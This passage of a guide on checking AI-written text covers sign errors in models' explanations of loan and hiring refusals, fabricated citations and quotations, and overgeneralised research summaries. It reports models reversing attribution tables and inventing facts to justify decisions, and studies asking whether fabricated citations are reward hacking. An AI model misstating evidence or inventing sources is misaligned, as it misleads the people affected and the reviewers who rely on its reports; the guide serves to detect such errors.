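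Van den Bulck and colleagues took 100 adverse decisions from each dataset. For each decision, five language models received the person's details, comparable figures for people the system had accepted, the predicted risk and the three features with the largest SHAP values. Each model wrote an explanation of up to 250 words. A sixth model, from a company that made none of the five, extracted the claims about the features from each explanation without seeing the table. A program then compared these claims with the table. The researchers checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

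They calculated three scores for each explanation:

- *Value accuracy* is the share of stated feature values that match the input ("48 months").
- *Sign accuracy* is the share of features with the right direction, for or against the person.
- *Rank accuracy* is the share of features in the right place in the order of importance.

All three use the same formula:

accuracy = c / (n − m)

Here *n* is the number of features to score, *m* is the number for which the explanation gives nothing to compare, and *c* is the number of correct statements. Value accuracy also covers any features the explanation mentions outside the top three.

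Suppose the three most important features in the loan case are loan length, payment history and loan amount, in that order, and a model writes: "Your 60-month term counted most against you, followed by the amount you asked for. Your payment history also counted against you."

| Feature | Attribution table and record | Explanation | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 48 months, against, first | 60 months, against, first | Wrong | Right | Right |
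| Payment history | No late payments, in favour, second | No value, against, third | Not stated | Wrong | Wrong |
| Loan amount | €9,000, against, third | No value, against, second | Not stated | Right | Wrong |

Value accuracy is 0 / (3 − 2), or 0%, because the only value stated in the explanation is wrong. Sign accuracy is 2/3, or 67%, and rank accuracy is 1/3, or 33%. Swapping two features makes both of their ranks wrong, so rank accuracy counts one ordering mistake as two.

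The average results over all four datasets, with the protected attributes visible to the language models, were:

| Model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| ministral-14b | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

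All five models copied values fairly well. Sign accuracy varied most, from 71.2% to 98.6%, so a check that only compares numbers would have missed most of the difference between the best and worst models. The two most expensive models were the most accurate overall. Some of these models were already old at the time of the study (gpt-4o-mini dates from July 2024), and newer ones probably make fewer of these errors.

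In 86% of the sign errors, the explanation gave a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal, as sentence B does. The smaller models did this with 51% to 59% of favourable features, compared with 3% for claude-sonnet-4-6. Sign accuracy partly hides this problem, because a model that presents every feature as a reason for refusal still gets the sign right for the features that did count against the person. A checker with little time should start with the features that counted in the person's favour.

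In the German loan data, the three features that sound bad but counted in the person's favour accounted for 43% of the sign errors: having no checking account, having no savings or unknown savings, and having a credit history in the category "critical". Gpt-4o-mini never described these features correctly, while claude-sonnet-4-6 and gpt-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time.

An explanation can score 100% on all three measures and still contain unsupported claims. One loan explanation by claude-sonnet-4-6 got perfect scores but added that a low account balance "signals limited financial cushion" and had raised concerns about repayment. The table shows that the balance counted against the applicant, but not why. The three measures cover only what the table records, so they don't test the reasons a model adds.

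### Why models reverse the table

Van den Bulck and colleagues read the explanations behind the differences between social groups and found two main causes. The first is that a model's prior expectations can override the table. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini got the direction wrong in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that people with longer experience are more stable and committed. In the German loan data, the model put the checking account first whatever the table showed.

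The second cause is that models misstate facts to fit the decision. In a third of the student cases, all three of the most important features favoured passing. The student still had to take remedial classes because the researchers had set the cut-off at a predicted 10% risk of failing, low enough to include students with mostly good records. An accurate explanation would have been that the main factors were favourable but the risk was still above the cut-off. Instead, ministral-14b and mistral-large-2512 described strengths as weaknesses. For example, their explanations for students who had never failed a class included "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

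In the Saudi data, gpt-4o-mini replaced an employee's details with the most common value among accepted employees, then gave a reason based on the replacement. It told employees who had received job offers from other companies that they had received few, and that this could point to "a lack of confidence" in their present job. The first claim contradicts the input and the second is speculation based on that false claim, so a checker who corrects the first should also delete the second.

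#### Unequal errors

These errors affected some groups more than others because the details that triggered them were more common in those groups. In the Saudi data, 53% of women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of men. GPT-4o-mini therefore gave the right direction for the most important feature in only 37% of women's explanations, compared with 70% of men's. The gap by age was similar, with 34% for employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% for older employees.

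To test whether the model was reacting to age itself, the researchers labelled the younger employees as older and left everything else the same. Accuracy barely changed, from 34% to 32%. The cause was the employees' work experience, so hiding their ages from the model would not have fixed the problem.

Hiding protected attributes sometimes led to more errors. With the attributes hidden, gpt-4o-mini replaced the information about job offers in 20 of 38 cases, compared with 6 of 38 when they were included. Its value accuracy for women fell from 95.6% to 84.2%.

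The study found 19 statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups or between versions of the prompt. None involved claude-sonnet-4-6 or gpt-4.1, which made too few of the triggering errors for such differences to appear. But with only 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed smaller differences. It also used one prompt template and one explanation per model for each version of a case, so it doesn't show how much the errors would vary between attempts.

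The three scores missed contradictions about the student's health because health had no entry in the attribution table. The prompt stated that the scoring system had not used health, yet gpt-4o-mini mentioned it in 27.9% of explanations for students in poor health, compared with 1.8% for those in good health. Nearly half of these mentions claimed that health affected the outcome. A statement such as "poor health can make it harder to study" is compatible with the prompt as a general remark, but contradicts it when given as a reason for this decision. A checker therefore needs to compare the explanation with the instructions and notes in the supplied input as well as with the table.

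### Sending the errors back for correction

He and Martens built a system that corrects such errors automatically. It works in a loop:

1. A language model writes an explanation of the four most important features in the attribution table.
2. An evaluator model extracts the rank, direction and value that the explanation gives for each feature.
3. A simple program compares these with the table and lists the mismatches.
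4. The first model revises the explanation, and the loop repeats until the program finds no mismatch or the system reaches a set number of rounds.

The report for sentence B would be that the explanation contains a sign error for payment history. In some versions of the system, a critic adds instructions, such as to change the influence from negative to positive. Other versions also have a reviewer that suggests how to make the text read better.

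He and Martens tested the system on 100 explanations from five datasets, covering topics such as exam results, credit and diabetes. An older DeepSeek model had written four sets of explanations, and they chose the worst to leave more room for improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing all the work of evaluation and revision, the number of explanations with reported errors changed as follows:

| Feedback to the writing model | At the start | After two revisions |
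|---|---|---|
| List of errors only | 30 | 3 |
| Errors and instructions worded by a model | 30 | 9 |
| Errors and instructions worded by fixed rules | 30 | 8 |
| Model-worded instructions and style suggestions | 30 | 28 |
| Rule-worded instructions and style suggestions | 30 | 25 |

When Claude received only a list of errors, sign accuracy rose from 95.8% to 100% and rank accuracy from 90.5% to 99%. This worked better than giving it detailed instructions, because Claude could look up the right answer in the table and reword whatever was unclear. Other models did better with more guidance. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp left 14 faulty explanations with the list alone and 5 with model-worded instructions.

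The style suggestions undid much of the benefit. For example, the reviewer might recommend grouping all the favourable factors, which reads well but breaks the order of importance. The reviewer also sometimes suggested reversing a feature's direction to fit common sense, the same error the system was meant to remove. Anyone who edits an explanation for style should therefore check it against the table again.

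Many of the remaining errors were false alarms caused by vague wording. For example, an explanation of a football prediction described one factor as having "slightly" improved a team's chances and another as a "minor" boost. Readers could reasonably disagree about which mattered more, and the evaluator models ranked them differently. He and Martens tried to solve this by having five models extract the information and taking a majority vote. With voting, Claude's simplest version ended with one faulty explanation instead of three, but DeepSeek, which was already good at extraction, did worse because weaker models could outvote it. Clearer wording, such as "the second most important factor", avoids the problem.

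The same evaluator guides the revisions and counts the remaining errors, so the count is only as reliable as the evaluator. He and Martens reviewed the explanations it flagged by hand, but they did not systematically check the ones it passed, relying instead on an earlier study in which a similar extractor had missed no errors. Their scoring is also more generous than the formula in the fairness study, because it counts a missing value as correct. It would give the worked example above a value accuracy of 67% instead of 0%, although the only value in the explanation is wrong.

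The loop would probably fix sentence B, but it would not change sentences C (the central bank study), D (the general claim about borrowers) or E (the guess about the applicant's plans), because none of them contains a rank, direction or value to compare.

### Contradictions in summaries of documents

Most documents have no list of values and directions, so a checker has to compare meanings. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) checked 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles this way. The summaries came from the summarising tools in three web browsers. A language model split each summary into sentences that made sense on their own, then labelled each sentence as supported by the article, contradicted by it or impossible to verify from it.

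| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| Perplexity Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Google Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% |
| Average | 82.8% | 2.5% | 14.7% |

Unverifiable sentences were about six times as common as contradicted ones. Xia and colleagues read 90 of the summaries closely and found that few errors were wholly invented. Most came from imprecise wording when the tool shortened or rephrased the article, or from extra background information. Sentences that compress the original are therefore the most worth checking for contradictions, because a qualification or a date can easily change.

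The figures for news summaries are not directly comparable with those for attribution tables. A news summary mostly repeats what an article states, while an explanation of a refusal has to justify a decision, and the need to do so was one of the two pressures that led models to reverse the tables.

A low contradiction rate should also be compared with the rate for human writers, who make these errors too. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and clinician summaries for 401 newborn babies leaving intensive care in India. It counted a contradiction only when the chart and the summary covered the same item and disagreed, and it treated omissions and unsupported additions separately. The AI summaries had fewer contradictions than the clinicians' summaries. But gpt-4o-mini wrote the AI summaries and scored all the summaries,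 and the researchers had refined its prompts over 15 rounds using omissions found in earlier summaries. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model is more accurate than clinicians, though the definitions would work equally well with human checkers.

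## Finding fabricated facts

Sentence C of the loan explanation ("A 2024 central bank study found that such loans default twice as often") cites a study that isn't in the file, so the checker has to look for it elsewhere. A claim is a fabricated fact if it names something specific that someone could look up, such as a source, an event, a number, a quotation or a detail of the case, and an adequate search finds no trace of it.

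If the search finds the study, sentence C is a mistaken fact if it misreports the result, and true but absent from the input if it doesn't. One way to tell mistaken facts from fabricated ones is to try writing a correction. "The study found a 30% higher default rate, not double" corrects a mistake about a real study, but a claim about an invented study can't be corrected this way because there is no real result to report.

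References blur the line between fabricated and mistaken facts because each one contains several details. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, counts a real work with the wrong year or journal as real, but counts a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, call a reference fabricated only if they can find no paper with its title, and they score the journal, year and authors separately. Their method suits explanations better, because "this paper exists" and "these people wrote it" are separate claims. If the paper exists but the author list is wrong, the author list is a mistaken fact.

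### What counts as an adequate search

The right place to look depends on the particular:

| Particular | Where to look | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Several indexes that cover the field, by title and by identifier | Relying on an index that leaves out this kind of source |
| Quotation | The named work, then the speaker's other writing and interviews | Stopping at the named work |
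| Statistic | The body that collects such figures, for the same population, period and unit | Accepting the same number about something else |
| Event | Official statements and local news for the place and date | Counting copies of one rumour as separate reports |
| Private case detail | The whole supplied input, then the organisation's other records and the person concerned | Expecting a public search to settle it |

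Topaz and colleagues searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for every cited title and reviewed each close match by hand. They also checked whether the identifier led to the same paper. Both steps are necessary. One model gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper, so anyone who only followed the number would have concluded that the study didn't exist.

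Academic indexes don't cover American court decisions, so Naboulsi looked up legal citations in CourtListener, a database of court opinions, and recorded any that had no match there as unverifiable rather than fabricated. The automatic lookup still agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. It couldn't distinguish a nonexistent citation from one missing from its databases, or determine whether a real work supported the claim. Naboulsi therefore added a judge model that searched the web. This helped, but whenever the searches worked poorly, the judge failed to confirm real works and the fabrication count rose.

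Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, an audit of 111 million references in scientific papers. Their first title search failed to match 4.9% of the references. Removing non-academic sources reduced this to 2.33%, and correcting badly extracted titles reduced it to 1.54%. They then ran a final search of Google Scholar. Some references remained unmatched even in papers from before ChatGPT, so they count only the rise above that earlier level as hallucination and don't label any individual reference.

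A checker with one claim has no such baseline to subtract, so the label "not found" has to stay provisional. The checker should record where they looked, when, and with what search terms. The evidence of fabrication is stronger if something else is where the item should be, such as a different article on the cited pages of the journal.

#### Invented quotations in print

In May 2026, the author Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects the idea of truth. Within a week, *The New York Times* asked him about several suspicious quotations, and he confirmed that AI tools had invented or misattributed them. He had used ChatGPT and Claude while working on the book and had sent the claims that came from AI to a fact-checker.

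The errors were of different kinds. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said a quotation attributed to her misrepresented her views. A quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre contained several invented words, although he said it didn't misrepresent him. The book also attributed a real remark that Meredith Broussard made in a radio interview to her book *Artificial Unintelligence*. This last error is a mistaken fact, but a checker who searched only her book would have called the quotation fabricated.

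The technology journalist Kyle Orland pointed out that fact-checkers usually assume a writer has copied direct quotations word for word. With AI-assisted text, they have to trace every quotation to its source.

#### Private details

Suppose the loan explanation had included "You told our adviser in March that you had lost your job." No public source could confirm or refute this, so the checker would read the whole input, including any notes, then look at the lender's call records and perhaps ask the applicant. If the call records confirmed the claim but the saved input didn't contain it, the checker should find out whether the saved input is complete, because the model is unlikely to have guessed such a specific detail.

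### Checking sentence C

The worksheet splits sentence C into C1, that a 2024 central bank study reported a finding on such loans, and C2, that such loans default twice as often. C1 is harder to search for than an ordinary reference because it lacks a title, an author and the name of the central bank. For a loan in euros, the checker might start with the European Central Bank and the national central bank of the lender's country. The search should cover research papers, stability reports and statistical releases, and include the years around 2024 in case the date is wrong.

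| What the search finds | C1: the study | C2: the default rate |
|---|---|---|
| A 2024 study with a doubled rate | True but absent from the input | True but absent from the input |
| A 2024 study with a rate 30% higher | True but absent from the input | Mistaken fact |
| A 2022 study with a doubled rate | Mistaken fact (the year) | True but absent from the input |
| No study, but official loan figures that show a doubled rate | Fabricated fact | True but absent from the input |
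| No study and no figures | Fabricated fact | Fabricated fact |

In the invented case, no such study exists, so C1 is fabricated. C2 is also fabricated unless other lending figures support it.

### Where recent detection tools draw the line

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trains language models to find, label and correct errors, separates factual errors that established knowledge can directly refute from those it can't. The first kind is a *fact contradiction*, such as answering "Barcelona" when asked where Lionel Messi plays now. The second is a *fact fabrication*, which takes two forms. A *fabricated entity* is wholly invented, such as the "Sapphire Lattice", an underwater crystal network that supposedly turns tropical seas turquoise. A *fictional attribution* is an invented claim about a real entity, such as the claim, in an answer about *Animal Farm*, that Tsar Nicholas II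 took part in secret talks with the British government about a new form of monarchy in Eastern Europe.

A central bank study that doesn't exist would be a fabricated entity. Saying that the central bank warned against such loans in 2024, when it never did, would be a fictional attribution. A fictional attribution is harder to check, because a search for the bank returns plenty of genuine material, and harder to define. Xu and colleagues say in their definition that reliable sources can neither confirm nor disprove a fictional attribution, but in their checklist for annotators they say that careful analysis can refute one.

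Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, also separate contradiction from fabrication. They tested judge models, including *decision models*, which choose from fixed labels and give a probability for each instead of writing text. In their instructions, a wrong date, number or name is a contradiction if known facts refute it, and an invented or unverifiable detail is a fabrication. Like Huang and colleagues, they count overclaims as fabrication, including disputed or speculative statements presented as established fact.

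| Example | Kind | Xu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented central bank study | Fabricated fact | Fabricated entity | Fabrication |
| An invented warning from a real central bank | Fabricated fact | Fictional attribution | Fabrication |
| A real study with the wrong figure | Mistaken fact | Fact contradiction | Contradiction |
| "People who choose long terms manage money badly" | Unsupported generalisation | No separate class | Fabrication (overclaim) |

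The last row matters because a tool that uses Liu and colleagues' definitions would include generalisations among the claims it marks as fabricated. A checker would have to take these out, because looking them up can't settle whether they are true.

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that fabrications are easier to detect than mistakes. Their main model's F1 score was 81.5 for fabricated entities and 70.5 for fictional attributions, but only 35.9 for errors in a single fact. Giving the model relevant Wikipedia passages raised its scores for the two kinds of fabrication to 98.0 and 87.9, but its score for single-fact errors rose only to 37.8.

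The test was probably too easy, though, because GPT-4o had written the fabrications on request. Liu and colleagues ran a newer model, gpt-6-sol, on the same test set and on FAVABench, a collection of errors that ChatGPT and Llama models made on their own. It missed 8% of the responses with fabrications in the first set and 41% in the second. Some of the difference may come from the overclaims in FAVABench. The model also received only the question and the answer, with no evidence to check them against. A checker can use its verdicts to decide where to search first, but still has to search for evidence.

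### Fabrication in fact-checking explanations

*CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models check Chinese news claims and shows how common fabrication is compared with other faults in their explanations. The researchers collected about 20,000 true and false claims from websites that debunk rumours. Eleven models each judged 2,000 of these claims and explained their verdicts. Annotators compared the 22,000 explanations with the evidence on the websites and found 4,891 flawed.

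| Flaw in *CANDY* | Explanations | Share of flawed | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | 1,703 | 34.8% | Fabricated fact |
| Factual inconsistency | 1,340 | 27.4% | Mistaken fact |
| Overgeneralised reasoning | 716 | 14.6% | Unsupported generalisation or speculation |
| Under-informativeness | 451 | 9.2% | None (too cautious to be useful) |
| Context inconsistency | 362 | 7.4% | Contradiction of the input |
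| Logical inconsistency | 314 | 6.4% | None (conflicts within the explanation) |
| Instruction inconsistency | 5 | 0.1% | None (departs from the task) |

Fabrication was the most common flaw and affected about 8% of all the explanations. Each flawed explanation has only one label, so the true share could be higher.

In one example, a rumour claimed that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. The model answered that this was not a rumour, citing a police report on the suspect's motive and saying that the local government had confirmed the number of victims. The police had investigated and found that no such case had occurred. The model took the killings from the rumour but added the police report and the government's confirmation, which are the details that would persuade a reader. Searching for the police statement would lead a checker to the denial, while searching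 for the killings might turn up only copies of the rumour.

When Guo and colleagues turned claims that had previously caused errors into questions, GPT-4o's fabrication rate fell to 14%, and its answers more often included reasoning about the claim or acknowledged a gap in knowledge. They conclude that models tend to go along with claims phrased as statements. Factual inconsistency often came from outdated knowledge instead, as when a model named Joe Biden as the current president.

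The *CANDY* category is slightly broader than "fabricated fact". It includes "It was reported by reputable media outlets", which names no outlet and so gives a checker almost nothing to look up. Most of the models also date from 2023 or 2024. The counts are therefore better evidence of which faults to look for than of how often current models produce them.

### How often newer models fabricate

More recently, Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply it without searching the web. Overall, the models fabricated 55.4% of their responses, while the five released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of theirs.

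Fabrication rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was low partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated.

Finding a real paper was also no guarantee of describing it correctly:

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Every detail correct |
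|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 48.1% |

The difference came mostly from the author lists. The models usually named the first author correctly and invented the rest. A checker who looked up only the title, year and first author would miss most of these mistakes.

This test was demanding because the prompt asked for complete details and 50 of the 69 passages had originally contained an invented reference. Models that can search the web may do much better.

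*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* found an even wider range when it tested 57 models on classifying microbes that don't exist. The models could answer "NA", but on average they classified the invented species in 33.6% of cases. The rate was 0.5% for gpt-5-nano and 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct.

*Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* is closer to the loan case because its models explained why incidents had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fabricated or inaccurate information in 11% of cases and o3 in 61%, but these figures don't separate fabrications from mistakes, and both models are now old. None of these rates applies directly to loan explanations, because they depend heavily on the model, the subject and how much specific detail the prompt requires.

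#### Fabricated references in published papers

Authors do not catch all of these references before publication. When Zhao and colleagues followed preprints to their journal versions, 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. They estimate that 2025 papers in four large research collections would contain 146,932 hallucinated references if the trend up to August continued. These references are spread thinly across many papers, so a few genuine references at the top of a list are little evidence that the rest are genuine.

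Reviewers can easily miss fabricated references because many of their parts are real. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) notes that Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that fabricated references often joined real authors' names to invented titles. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) adds that the fabricated references in their study always named real journals and were more likely than genuine ones to include a hyperlink (18% against 5%). Those figures come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but a checker still has to follow the link and search for the title.

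### Why models fabricate

The best-known explanation is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They argue that training makes some false statements likely and that grading then rewards models for making them.

The first part concerns *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that errors arise even if every document it learns from is true. They use the model to sort statements into valid and false, calling a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. On a test made up of half valid and half randomly chosen false statements, the sorting errors set a minimum for the errors in the text the model generates:

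generated error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

Here *V* is the number of valid statements, *E* is the number of plausible false ones, and *δ*, which is usually small after pretraining, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. For a person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misclassifies 10% of such statements and *δ* is close to zero, at least about 19% of the birthday statements it generates will be false.

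Sorting errors are most common for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from many examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday from unrelated text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a pretrained model would be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The details of a little-known study are similarly hard to infer, which helps explain why models often get references wrong.

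Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, which is never worse than abstaining. If tests deducted *L* points for a wrong answer, the average would be *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and guessing would beat abstaining only when *p* was greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a three-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

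*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the argument and adds an experiment. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each factual question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. The method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated how the test scored errors and abstentions, the method improved the scores of all four models.

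#### Objections and tests

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* discusses this account alongside a more pessimistic one, a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, if abstaining doesn't count as one. The two results are compatible if the proof applies to models that have to answer every question. A loan explanation doesn't need to cite research, so the proof doesn't excuse sentence C.

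The exam comparison also fits explanations less well than trivia questions, because nobody marks a loan explanation against an answer key. Training on human preferences may be a closer match. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hesitant ones, so a model trained on their ratings learns to sound certain. An invented study could also earn a good rating if the rater didn't look it up.

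Naboulsi tested this idea on twelve saved versions of three models. For each model, one version came from before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and three came from successive stages of that training. Each version answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one citation that was invented or didn't support the claim:

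| Version of the model | Plain question | Question that asks for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Before assistant training | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| After assistant training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Among the trained models, asking for citations still produced a rate 28.4 percentage points higher than asking for a long answer. The figures in the first row are low partly because the untrained versions rarely cited anything.

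But one important prediction failed. Naboulsi expected that if rewards were driving the behaviour, fabrication would rise most steeply on questions about real but obscure works, where the incentive to invent is strongest, and it didn't. Naboulsi concludes that rewards are a possible but unproven cause, because the models may have been following the instruction to provide citations. Either way, a lender whose prompt asks for supporting research makes a sentence like C more likely.

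Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) did this for question answering, though not for citations. Giving models a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced their wrong answers without badly hurting their performance, especially in larger models.

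## Finding generalisations that the case evidence does not back

Sentence D of the loan explanation ("People who choose long terms manage money badly, so you are a poor risk") generalises about everyone who picks a long term, then applies that generalisation to one applicant. Either step can be wrong on its own. In medicine, for example, a trial result can be accurate for the patients in the trial but wrong for patients in general, and a pattern that holds for most patients may not hold for a particular one.

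A checker finds claims that are broader than their evidence by comparing the scope of the two. The checker also asks which fact about the case shows that a pattern applies to it, in order to find patterns applied to the wrong case.

### Comparing the scope of the claim and the evidence

Suppose the lender had given the model a study of its own customers. Of those who took out loans of 48 months or more between 2015 and 2019, 30% defaulted, compared with 20% of those with shorter loans. A model could widen this result in at least four ways:

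| What to compare | Evidence | Wider claim |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | 30% of long-term borrowers defaulted | "Long-term borrowers default" |
| Population | Customers of one lender | "Across Europe, long-term borrowers defaulted more often" |
| Time | Loans made from 2015 to 2019 | "Long-term borrowers default more often today" |
| Strength | Long terms and defaults occurred together | "Long terms lead to default" |

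"Long-term borrowers default" is a *generic*, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantifier such as "some" or "30%". Generics are hard to check because they can mean some, most or all. A checker can add the quantifier that a typical reader would assume, then see whether the evidence supports the resulting claim. Here the evidence supports "some long-term borrowers default" but not "most long-term borrowers default".

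*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives a medical example. A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide found that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The population is about the same, but the summary leaves out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo. It also calls the drug safe, but the trial's stated conclusion doesn't mention safety, so a checker would have to look for support elsewhere in the abstract.

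Outcomes and comparisons therefore belong on the checklist too. *meta-pipe* (2026), a system of AI agents that writes reviews of medical research, scans its drafts for twelve kinds of overclaim. One is a conclusion about safety drawn from data on effectiveness alone. Another is a claim that one treatment beats another when no study compared the two. A third is a recommendation for "all patients with cancer" based on a study of one type of breast cancer.

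### How often summaries widen research findings

Peters and Chin-Yee carried out the largest test of this problem. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of them based on abstracts and 600 on full articles, all from leading medical and scientific journals. They then looked for three markers of a broad conclusion:

| Marker | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Disinformation harmed the climate beliefs of participants in an experiment | Disinformation undermines "individuals' beliefs in climate change" |
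| Present tense | Coffee with caffeine "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
| Action-guiding statement | The results support using the Mediterranean diet in patients with heart disease | The diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach |

If any statement of results in a text had at least one of these markers, the coders classed the whole text as generalised. This applied to 20% of the original medical abstracts. For the models' summaries of the same abstracts, the share depended on the model and the prompt:

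| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

Claude 2, which received only the plain request, scored 19%, slightly below the abstracts themselves. Several newer models did worse than older ones, although ChatGPT-4.5 (41%) did better than ChatGPT-4o.

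Asking the models for accuracy nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion, and made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, just as telling people not to think of something tends to make them think of it, but they did not test this. Reducing the randomness of the models' output did help. The odds were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7.

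They also compared three of the models with human experts who had summarised the same 100 clinical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The models' summaries generalised more often than the experts' did, with an odds ratio of 4.85. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times" as likely, but odds are not the same as probability. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, this ratio would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the share.

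Other human writers may be less careful than these experts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts of papers evaluating AI extend a finding about particular models to "AI" as a whole. Readers could make the same mistake with Peters and Chin-Yee's results, which concern ten models from 2025 or earlier and varied greatly from model to model.

### When a broader wording is justified

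Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the study counts every broader wording as an error, whether or not the evidence justifies it. He argues that abstracts are short and cautious, while a paper's discussion section routinely goes further. Readers expect a summary to include some of this interpretation.

Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this. They write that broad conclusions can be justified and can make research easier to understand, and that they used the original text only as a baseline. Their scoring puts serious and slight changes in the same category. One summary wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with less cancer where the original had "was associated", while still attributing the finding to the study. That counts as an overgeneralisation, as the dulaglutide summary does, although it is much less likely to mislead anyone.

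But abstracts may be less cautious than Grawitch assumes. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion, so a summary can match the abstract exactly and still overstate the findings.

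Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that the limits on a finding are part of the finding, so removing them produces a different claim. How much a summary can safely leave out depends on its use. Someone deciding whether to read a paper may need only the direction of the result, while someone writing a clinical guideline needs the conditions under which it holds. They concede that without a summary people often read nothing, and that even an overstated summary may be better than that. They worry most that people will save a summary made for one purpose and reuse it for another. This is a prediction, as nobody has yet tracked how machine-written summaries are reused.

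A loan applicant probably can't see the study behind a claim, so they would have trouble working out any limits that the explanation leaves out. The explanation should therefore state the claim's limits.

#### Do generics make findings clearer?

*Generics in science communication*, a later study by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), examined how readers interpret these wordings. In it, 432 people, along with ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, read research conclusions written as generics ("statins reduce…"), in the past tense, or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"), and rated how widely each applied on a five-point scale.

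Overall, generics were rated about a third of a point broader than past-tense or hedged versions. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated generics as narrower than laypeople did, while both models rated them as broader. So when a scientist writes "statins reduce heart attacks" with a narrow meaning in mind, both the public and a language model may interpret it more broadly.

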